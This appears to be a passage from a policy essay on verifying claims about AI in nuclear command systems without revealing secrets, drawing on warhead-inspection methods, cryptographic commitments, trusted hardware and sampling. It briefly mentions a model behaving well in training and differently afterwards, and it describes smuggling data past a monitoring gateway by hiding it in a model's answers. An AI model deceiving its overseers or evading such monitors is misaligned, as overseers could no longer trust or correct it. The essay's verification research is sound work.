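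Some AI safety rules resemble the early lock because they can be stated in a sentence. For example, a state could tell its rival that it never lets a warning model update itself in service, or that operators can always see the original sensor data. A method for testing a particular network against faked infrared signals is more like the later locks because it is hard to explain without describing the sensor.

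A rival that hears of a safety device cannot tell whether the crews use it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command for years kept the missiles' unlock code set to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

### The 2023 exercise

The State Department sponsored an early attempt to find similar measures for AI. For *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues held roundtables, two workshops and a tabletop exercise on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Participants included senior people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, as well as AI researchers, notably in AI safety. Chinese and Russian views were missing because, according to the study, the two governments had largely avoided such discussions.

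Players in the exercise advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. They had to decide whether to put AI into their nuclear command system and how to respond when a rival did so. Later rounds introduced, in order, software that combined sensor data, software that advised on decisions, an attack on that software, and AI for choosing targets.

Players trusted human advisers more than machines, the reverse of automation bias. They accepted a program for limiting casualties fairly easily but were much more wary of one that estimated escalation risk. Some were willing to run an AI system during the crisis to see how well it did, but not to act on its output. Testing was a top priority throughout, and players feared that a rival in a hurry would skip it.

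Some players also suggested telling the adversary that their systems were still in research and development. The game treated them as working systems, so this would have been misleading unless the players held them back as demonstrations. The suggestion shows how tempting it is to understate a system's development status in a crisis, even for people who have come to discuss confidence-building.

These findings come from a single exercise among Americans, and Wehsener and colleagues do not report the number of players. They say the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew what to ask. The researchers and policymakers even understood the word "explainability" differently, with the researchers taking it to mean technical methods for making a model's results understandable and the policymakers taking it to mean an expert who could tell them why the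 model had reached its answer.

The study proposed twelve measures of four kinds: limits on the use of AI, standards for safety and responsible use, better crisis communication, and education and exchange of knowledge. It gave each measure a scale from less to more effort and international collaboration, without numerical scores. For testing, the least demanding option was a statement by an American official that the United States would develop test standards for its own nuclear systems and follow them. The next was sharing standards with allies, and possibly adversaries. The most demanding was a multilateral agreement on standards, with inspections.

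The scale helps a diplomat choose a first step, but it combines effort and collaboration, which don't always go together. Testing every AI program in NC3, for example, would take enormous effort but no collaboration. The scale also doesn't rate how much a measure would reassure a rival or how much secret information it would require, which are the main considerations for classified systems.

IST has continued the work, but progress has been slow. After a workshop in April 2025, it concluded that no framework credibly covers the certification of AI in military systems, let alone in NC3 (Institute for Security and Technology, *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*, 2025). It has since set up four working groups and an executive committee with representation from Strategic Command. A plenary session in May drew 83 people, and IST has promised final recommendations by late 2026 (Institute for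 Security and Technology, *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts*, 2026). That summer, its staff were still discussing "emerging findings" at Strategic Command's annual symposium (Cortino, *IST at STRATCOM*, 2026).

There seems to be demand for such measures. Of the 42 experts who answered the nuclear questions in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey, 72 per cent wanted confidence-building measures specific to AI, such as sharing information about its use in NC3 (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*).

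### Exchanging criteria, categories and training practice

Much of what states could exchange concerns procedure. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe several levels of openness in the proceedings of a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. At the least revealing level, a state could define which capabilities need extra approval or name the officials who must give it. It could go further and publish minimum performance standards or share its basic test methods. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already does some of this, although critics find it too vague.

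Shared test criteria are useful because two states can both truthfully report perfect test scores even when their tests support very different claims about reliability. Suppose a state wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its program raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 10,000 ambiguous events. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent tests would be 0.9999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 tests, so the state needs about that many without a single false alarm. A state that has run only 300 tests without a false alarm has shown, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 100.

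Two rivals could therefore agree to state how many tests they require, how many of these use simulated events, and what level of confidence they demand. They need not disclose results for any sensor or kind of missile. Stating these requirements would reveal how much error each state will tolerate. That would help an attacker somewhat, but far less than knowing where the errors occur.

A common list of failure categories would also help. It might separate false alarms, missed launches, corrupted data, operators who trust the system too much, and operators who ignore it when it is right. Each state could say which categories it tests for and use the same terms in incident reports. Rivals could ask about any missing category. But a missing category would also point to an untested weakness, so a state should check that it tests for everything on the list before it publishes.

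Training practice is probably the easiest subject to discuss, because crews everywhere face similar problems with automation. Officers from both sides could compare how they teach operators to question a recommendation, how often they use false data in drills, and how they check that people can still do the job without the software. They should leave out staffing details. A syllabus proves little about how crews behave on duty, but the other side might find something in it worth adopting.

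Fictional countries are useful in joint exercises because players need not reveal their own war plans. Players may still reveal habits unintentionally, or act more cautiously than a real commander would because the other side is watching. Shoker and colleagues suggest that rivals hold such games in informal settings between experts, but warn that even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low. Their example of a large multilateral exercise is a 2022 NATO cyber exercise attended by more than 2,000 specialists from 32 countries. Rivals would have to start much smaller.

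### Testing a stand-in

Rivals who cannot test each other's systems could test something similar that neither side minds exposing. A trial of an unclassified stand-in might go like this:

1. Engineers from both states build or choose a model that looks for missile launches in public or simulated infrared images.
2. They agree on what counts as a false alarm and a missed launch.
3. Each team tests the model separately, including with corrupted images and tired operators.
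4. The teams compare their scores and try to explain any differences.

If one side's team declares the model safe and the other's finds it dangerous, they have discovered a difference in standards that exchanging documents would not have revealed. Each side also sees how competent the other's testers are, and neither has to expose a real sensor, training set or alarm threshold.

But a good result for the stand-in is weak evidence about the classified system, because even an identical model can perform differently on a different mix of events. Suppose the model misclassifies 0.1 per cent of reflections of sunlight and 5 per cent of pieces of falling debris. If debris makes up 1 per cent of the test events, the overall error rate is about 0.15 per cent. If it makes up 10 per cent of what the real satellites detect, the rate is about 0.59 per cent, about four times as high. The real mix is secret,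 so the rival could not correct for the difference.

The real system will probably also differ from the stand-in in its design, training data and alarm threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, it is essential to test with data relevant to the deployment, which may be highly sensitive, and with operators in conditions as close to real ones as possible. A stand-in deliberately leaves out such data, and tests on it can only imitate real operating conditions.

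Wehsener and colleagues stress that one algorithm can raise very different safety concerns in different uses. A mistaken warning of an attack wastes some time if analysts treat it as an idea to check, but it could help start a war if they treat it as confirmation of what they already suspect. A trial on a stand-in model is therefore a better test of the testers than of the system, and it does not show whether either side has deployed anything like the model they examined together.

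### Which measures survive classification

A government can use the European Leadership Network's 2024 paper, *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, without a foreign partner. The paper covers fourteen risks to NC3 and nuclear decisions, including malfunctions, cyber-attacks, poor training and loss of trust between states. For each risk, it recommends guardrails and provides open-ended questions for self-assessment. One guardrail is to use AI in NC3 only in applications that have been thoroughly tested, and the matching questions cover how the state ensures this and which benchmarks it uses. Other guardrails call for fail-safe reviews, with questions about whether the state repeats them and acts on earlier findings.

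A government could answer every question in the framework in secret, which makes the framework easy to adopt but of little use to a rival. The framework also has no pass mark, and officials may be lenient when they judge their own work. One guardrail is that states should keep AI out of NC3 unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy", but each government can define those words to suit itself. The most useful question for confidence-building is how openly the state has told allies and adversaries about the fail-safe measures in its autonomous systems. A government could publish its answer to that question and keep its other answers secret.

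The OpenAI–Berkeley workshop took commercial AI as its starting point. It dealt with foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks, and private companies make most of these. Its six headline measures fare unevenly in a classified programme:

| Measure | What it involves | Inside a classified nuclear programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis hotlines | Direct contact when something goes wrong | Survives, because the message need not describe the system |
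| Incident sharing | Reports of failures and near misses | Survives for single events that a rival could notice, but not as an open database |
| Model and system cards | Documents on a model's uses, limits and test results | Only a short version survives, with the system's purpose and the person's role |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Marks that show where a text or image came from | Survives for messages between governments, but does not show whether a warning is correct |
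| Joint red-teaming and tabletop exercises | Experts attack a model together or rehearse a crisis | Survives with a stand-in or fictional countries |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Laboratories exchange test questions and safety data | General test methods survive; operational data do not |

System cards lose the most value when applied to secret systems, because a useful card lists the system's failures, and the owner of a warning system has to hide those. Shoker and colleagues add that outsiders struggle to verify a card even for commercial models, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Publishing test and approval procedures suits secret systems best, but the idea appears only in the body of the proceedings and is not one of its six measures.

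### Does shared safety help a rival to field AI sooner?

A prototype often can't enter operational use until it has been adequately tested, so a state that teaches a rival to test well may help it field a system that the rival's generals would otherwise have rejected. Players in the IST exercise similarly worried that adversaries could use what they learnt about test procedures to improve their own systems. Others replied that a more reliable system lowers the risk of nuclear war, whoever owns it. If a rival's software reports an attack that isn't happening, the rival could launch missiles at the state that withheld its safety methods.

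Which side is right depends on how much safer the help makes the system. Suppose a rival would field an AI warning system in six years without help and in four years with it. Over the next ten years, the system would then run for four years or for six. If the yearly chance of a dangerous error is r without help and s with it, the total risk is roughly 4r or 6s, so sharing reduces the risk only if s is less than two-thirds of r. With r at 2 per cent, the total without help is about 8 per cent. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent brings it down to about 3 per cent, but cutting it only to 1.5 per cent raises it to about 9 per cent. (This leaves out errors by the older system that the AI replaces. If the old one was worse, earlier fielding would be an advantage.)

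Shoker and colleagues think states can share safety research while withholding performance research, because the two are separate. That is plausible for a rule requiring a person to approve an action, but less convincing for testing, since engineers can use the errors a test finds to improve performance. In early warning, this improvement is mostly welcome, because a rival whose radar software raises fewer false alarms is less likely to launch by mistake. It may not be welcome in strategic AI, where a better test for software that searches for submarines would help a rival find them. The state that shared the test might gain little from the rival's greater accuracy.

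A state could therefore share methods for preventing false alarms and refuse to help with tracking. General techniques cannot be divided this way, because a good way to measure errors in missile detection may also work for submarine detection. But many general techniques for testing AI are already public, so sharing them would save a technically advanced rival little time. Specialised methods for nuclear sensors are the hard cases, because they could speed up deployment most and are the hardest to explain without revealing how the sensors work.

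## Checking claims about a classified system without revealing it

Even with a published test standard, a rival can still doubt whether the tests took place and whether the software that passed them is the software now in use. Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of convincing a foreign inspector that a sealed container holds a real warhead without revealing its design. They have solved parts of it in laboratories and exercises, but no treaty has yet relied on their more ambitious methods.

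### Warheads and information barriers

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector can recognise it through the wall of a container. The full readings would also contain clues to the weapon's composition and construction. Showing them to inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons would breach the NPT as well as the host's own secrecy rules. An information barrier gives the inspectors an answer without the readings:

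1. The host and the inspectors agree on what counts as a pass.
2. The host places the sealed container in front of a radiation detector.
3. A computer in a closed box compares the readings with the agreed criteria.
4. A green light means a pass and a red light means a failure.
5. The computer erases the readings.

Under the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed a device to check plutonium without revealing classified information about it. They wanted to put surplus weapons plutonium under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in a classified form. A container passed if it held plutonium, if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was no more than 0.1, as in weapons-grade material, and if the mass was above an agreed minimum. After nearly 200 meetings, the experts had a prototype and reported no technical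 obstacle to using the method.

The governments stopped the work anyway. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, but Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get permission to negotiate an agreement, and new leaders in both countries had other priorities.

The experts also left open who should build the box. A host may fear that it contains a hidden recorder, and inspectors may fear that its light always shows green. If the IAEA built it, the states might need 18 months to examine it. The experts preferred that the states build several copies. The IAEA would take away a sample to examine and keep the rest under seal. It would probably catch a host that had rigged every copy, and a host that rigged only a few could not be sure which ones the inspectors would use.

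*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which the two countries tested a simpler barrier. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania. The countries swapped their real roles and used radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium so that no British secrets could leak. The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time.

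The exercise also tested managed access, which means letting outsiders into a sensitive building under agreed restrictions. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches, wrote in numbered notepads that the hosts checked, and watched while Torland's staff took the measurements. Shrouds covered sensitive equipment. But seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, and some could have taken measurements without supervision.

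Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations, but this is fairly weak evidence because the two countries are allies and nobody in the exercise tried to cheat. The inspectors also could not show that the object was the declared bomb, a difficulty specialists call the initialization problem. The barrier confirmed only that the right radioactive material was present, so a lump of it in an empty casing might have passed. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011 between two nuclear-armed states, which were also allies.

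### Comparing warheads with zero knowledge

An information barrier collects secret data and then has to protect them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this makes the equipment hard to certify and authenticate. Their 2014 Nature article, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, developed an alternative in which nobody records the secret data during the inspection.

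The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by scientists at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, illustrate it with square roots. A simpler version uses remainders after division by 77. Alice claims to know a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23. (Her secret is 10, because 100 = 77 + 23.)

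1. Alice picks a random number, say 5, and announces two remainders. One is 25, the square of 5. The other is 36, which is the remainder of 25 × 23.
2. Bob chooses either 25 or 36 and asks for its square root.
3. If he chose 25, Alice answers 5. If he chose 36, she answers 50 (5 × 10), and Bob can check that 50² = 2,500 leaves a remainder of 36.

Neither answer alone reveals the 10. Someone who did not know it could prepare for one of Bob's questions but not both, so Bob would catch them half the time. Over ten rounds with fresh random numbers, their chance of passing every round is 1 in 1,024. Real proofs use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could find the 10 here by trial and error.

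The warhead version compares a test item with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. It uses tubes of gel in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into bubbles, so there are no electronics to rig. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,200 bubbles per tube, and that at one position the warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700. The host first exposes the tube for that position to neutrons in private until it holds 500 bubbles. It prepares two full sets of tubes this way, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the test item. After the neutron beam passes through a genuine warhead, every tube holds about 1,200 bubbles, so the inspectors see only the total they had already agreed on.

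If a fake let through enough neutrons for 900 bubbles, the total would be 1,400. The host could prepare a set of tubes to match the fake, but would have to guess where the inspectors would put those tubes. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

The results in the Nature article were calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, then tested the method with patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. An identical pattern gave counts that they could not distinguish from random noise. They easily detected three altered patterns: one reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth, in which aluminium replaced a single steel cube, gave a borderline result. A genuine item would deviate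 at least that much about once in 77 tests, so they recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small.

Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often a cheating host would succeed. Suppose a host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with one honest set of tubes and nine sets that match the fakes. The inspectors have a one in ten chance of putting the honest set behind the reference, in which case everything passes. If a wrong pairing escapes notice 10 per cent of the time, the host's chance of success is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Repeating the test lowers this chance.

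The Sandia review found that the method resembles a cryptographic proof only loosely. A computer can repeat a proof thousands of times, but each neutron measurement may take hours. A failed measurement also leaks secrets. If the beam never came on, the tubes would show the whole preload, which is the negative of the warhead's image, and even a slight misalignment could reveal the edges of its parts. Above all, the method shows only that the items are alike. They could all be empty containers, so the inspectors need an independent reason to trust the reference, such as having picked it from a deployed missile and guarded it ever since.

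Inspectors did use one radiation measurement under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Fujimoto and Benz recount that neutron readings let them tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which did not require authenticating a warhead. No treaty has required the other methods. Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, recalls that Washington and Moscow briefly discussed freezing their total numbers of warheads in 2020, and that Russia called the American verification proposals "unacceptable". APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a newsletter article on the Nature proposal, found little progress since the proposal was published and little need for any. Goldston called the situation "Wait and Hurry Up". Diplomats still rehearse such inspections, and VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop in which players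 negotiated how to verify warheads.

### Methods that could apply to AI

Four methods could help to check a claim about software. The table sets them beside the two warhead methods.

| Method | Input | Output | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information barrier | Radiation readings | Green or red light | The readings | The box, and the criteria for a pass |
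| Zero-knowledge comparison | A warhead's neutron image and a secret preload | Equal counts if the items match | The image | The reference warhead |
| Cryptographic commitment | A file and a secret random number | A short digital fingerprint | The file, until its owner opens it | The fingerprint method, and that the file is the one in use |
| Managed access | A visit under agreed rules | Observations and permitted measurements | Shrouded equipment and closed rooms | The instruments and seals |
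| Trusted hardware | The software that a processor loads | A signed record of its fingerprint | The program and its data | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine |
| Proof about a computation | A committed model and some data | A result, with evidence that the model produced it | Most or all of the model, depending on the method | The commitment, and that the data are genuine |

A cryptographic commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file or find another file with the same one. State A could publish the fingerprint of its test records in January. If a dispute arose in June, A could show the records to an agreed examiner, who would recompute the fingerprint and confirm that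 A had not rewritten them since. A should add a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, because a rival could otherwise guess a short declaration such as "no AI in this system", compute its fingerprint and check for a match. If A made a separate commitment for each document, it could later reveal one document and keep the others secret.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies cryptographic commitments to warhead tracking. It presents a working prototype that lets states prove they are complying with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data. The prototype combines hash functions, including the Russian standard, so that neither side has to rely on the other's. So far it has run only in simulation.

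Managed access would work much as it did in Torland. Inspectors in a command centre could ask a technician to compute the fingerprint of the running software and compare it with the one their government received months earlier. This check has the same problem as the green light, because the technician's screen might show the expected fingerprint whatever the computer was running. Norway and the United Kingdom also warn that a visit, like a series of written reports, can reveal secrets through answers that are each harmless on their own. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspection of data centres can often replace technical checks that do not work yet. States would probably be least willing to accept that substitute in nuclear command centres.

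**Trusted hardware** could replace the technician's screen. When a trusted processor starts up, it takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. Someone far away can check the signature. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) shows that the technology is already on sale for large AI models. Nvidia's chips can encrypt the model and its data in memory and on the links between processors, so the building's owner cannot read them.

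These products protect a customer from the company that rents out the computer, and are less suitable when the suspect is the state that owns both the computer and the building. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks to gain speed, and customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines. A government with a good laboratory might extract the signing key and forge the record. Beijing would also have to trust keys issued by an American company, unless it used Chinese chips, which Washington would have to trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore classes commercial versions as ready in the near term, but says a version fit for governance still needs research.

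**Proofs about a computation** show that a particular model produced a particular result. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the owner commits to the model's weights and every intermediate value in the calculation. The checker picks a random path from the network's output back to its input, and tests whether each value on the path follows from the weights and the values before it. The checker sees only the parts it tests, though repeated checks could reveal progressively more. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for training, which repeats selected blocks of the work inside trusted hardware and compares the results with the recorded fingerprints.

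A state could use such a proof after a false alarm to show that the declared program, and not a secret replacement, had raised it. But the proof would rely on data the state supplied, and it would still pass verification if those data differed from what the satellites had recorded.

### What researchers have built for AI agreements

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues find that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They expect the hardware layers to remain open to evasion until research progresses substantially, but think the layers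 that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation.

Their scheme covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for months at a time, so it could miss a small warning program. A limit on computing power would have the same problem. The layers that rely on people do not depend on scale, but they work poorly for classified systems because an engineer who told a rival what a nuclear command system contained would be committing espionage under most countries' laws, unless the government had agreed to the disclosure in advance.

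*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a gateway on every cable into and out of a data centre to fingerprint all the traffic. The inspecting side would receive only the fingerprints. It could later pick some at random, and the owner would have to send the original data behind them to a protected facility for checking. Each side would monitor the other's equipment through passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre and send a copy to each side, so they would not need a chip that both trusted. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

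Nobody has built the gateway, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months. They estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could still get about 40 megabits a second past it by hiding data in the wording of its model's answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Better methods for repeating a model's calculations exactly could shrink this leak, but they think trying to block every bit is probably futile. The remaining leak may be tolerable for a data centre, where most secret work would produce large files, but in nuclear warning the most important output could be a single bit indicating whether there is an attack.

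### Checking a sample

Inspectors could not examine every part of a nuclear command system, so they would have to check a sample. Suppose a state declares 200 NC3 components, 10 of which break an agreed rule, and inspectors check 20 at random. The chance that they miss all 10 is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

with one factor for each of the 10 offending components. The inspectors therefore have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one.

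| Situation | Chance of finding a violation |
| --- | --- |
| 10 of 200 break the rule; inspectors check 20 | 66% |
| The same, but each check detects only half the violations it meets | 40% |
| 10 of 200 break the rule; inspectors check 50 | 95% |
| 1 of 200 breaks the rule; inspectors check 20 | 10% |
| The offending components are missing from the declaration | 0% |

Whether a 66 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on what the state would lose if inspectors found a violation. It might deter a government that valued the agreement, but a 10 per cent chance might not deter one that needed only a single forbidden program. Raising the sample from 20 to 50 would give inspectors a much better chance of finding a violation, but it would also show them two and a half times as many secret components.

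The components to be inspected have to be chosen at random from a fixed list. If inspectors could choose freely, they might pick the components that interested their intelligence service, and if the host state chose, it would offer the ones most likely to pass. Instead, each side could commit to a secret number, and the two sides could then reveal their numbers together and combine them to select the sample. The host should also commit to a fingerprint for each component before the draw, so that it could not secretly replace the ones selected.

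None of this helps with a component that the state never declared. If it left all 10 offending components off the list, inspectors could check all the remaining 190 and find nothing wrong. Warhead inspectors have the same difficulty. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* considers it unlikely that inspections could confirm that a state had declared all its warheads, and calls the search for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand". To find undeclared components, a rival would have to rely on spies, defectors and satellites.

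### Behaviour, substitution and absence

A fingerprint identifies a program exactly but does not show how it behaves. Two governments could agree on the fingerprint of a warning model without one of them knowing how often it raised false alarms. They could try to build an information barrier for software, in which a closed computer ran the committed model on an agreed set of tests and showed only whether it passed. But the host would still want to withhold realistic sensor data, and it could tune the model to pass tests it knew in advance. Fujimoto and Benz add that an advanced model might comply with its instructions during training and behave differently afterwards. That concern applies more to large language models than to a small program that classifies heat signals.

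A state can also replace a system after inspectors have confirmed that it is the approved version. Trusted hardware could report at random times which program is running, but the state could leave the approved program on the inspected machine and take advice from a different machine. Legitimate updates also cause problems. A security patch changes the system's fingerprint, so the state would have to either notify its rival of every patch, which would reveal its maintenance schedule, or leave known faults in place.

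The hardest claim to prove is that a system uses no AI. A state can prove it has something by producing it, but to prove it doesn't, it has to account for every place the thing could be. This is manageable for nuclear weapons because inspectors can measure radiation. In March 2023 UNIDIR and its partners rehearsed an inspection at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland, under an imagined treaty requiring the removal of all nuclear weapons from such bases. According to Podvig, they tested two kinds of radiation measurement for confirming that suspicious objects were not nuclear, supported by satellite images. This is easier than authenticating a warhead, because when a container holds no weapon, measuring it can't reveal a weapon's design.

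Software gives off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a small neural network is a table of numbers that can sit in a file with any name and run on an ordinary processor. Inspectors could look for the specialised chips that large models need, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, does not cover ordinary processors or consumer graphics chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off AI hardware whose use nobody can verify, with inspectors or other approved checks confirming that it stays off. No government would switch off its missile-warning system to reassure a rival, but one might agree to keep AI chips out of a launch centre. That would exclude large models from the building but not small ones.

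Narrower claims are easier to check. The claim that there is no computer between a particular switch and a particular missile covers a few metres of cable, while the claim that there is no AI in a state's nuclear command system covers hundreds of systems and everything that feeds data into them.

### Physical evidence of human control

Inspectors can examine a physical switch more easily than a program. In American launch control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach, an arrangement tourists can see at a decommissioned centre in South Dakota. If a launch circuit contains a gap that a person must close by hand, an inspector could follow the cables on both sides, confirm that no motor or computer can bridge the gap, and seal the cabinet without seeing the launch codes, targets or warning software.

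Other evidence of human control is weaker or supports a different claim:

| Evidence | What it supports | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A manual switch in the launch circuit | A person has to act before a launch | Another route to the missile may bypass the switch |
| No cable from warning computers to launch equipment | Warning software cannot trigger a launch directly | A radio link, or a cable that inspectors never saw |
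| A log of human approvals, with fingerprints that the state published at the time | The state did not rewrite the log later | A program could have entered the approvals |
| A launch drill in front of observers | Crews know the manual procedure | The state may use a different one in war |

The manual switch is the best of these because it is hard to fake in front of someone who can touch it. But inspectors would have to check every route to the weapon. The United States can also launch its Minuteman missiles by radio from an aircraft, so even a perfect inspection of the underground launch centres would cover only one route. Submarines would be harder to inspect, because no navy would willingly let a rival trace the wiring of a missile boat. If engineers modernising a launch centre replaced the switch with an on-screen button, a person would still be in control, but inspectors would again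 have to judge software.

A state can offer such evidence without waiting for a treaty. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a list of UNIDIR studies, summarises a 2025 proposal by Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig for "demonstrative verification", in which a state sets out to prove its own compliance to an international audience. The state would publish a detailed procedure, rely on open data and perhaps invite independent observers. The proposal concerns nuclear arms control and space security, but a government could use the same approach to demonstrate the manual step in a training centre with the same equipment as an operational one. Observers would learn how the system is supposed to work. To believe that the operational centres have the same wiring, they would need access to at least a few of them, preferably ones they picked at random.

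Even then, the switch is evidence only about the last step. An inspector in the launch centre cannot tell how much software influenced the President's order.
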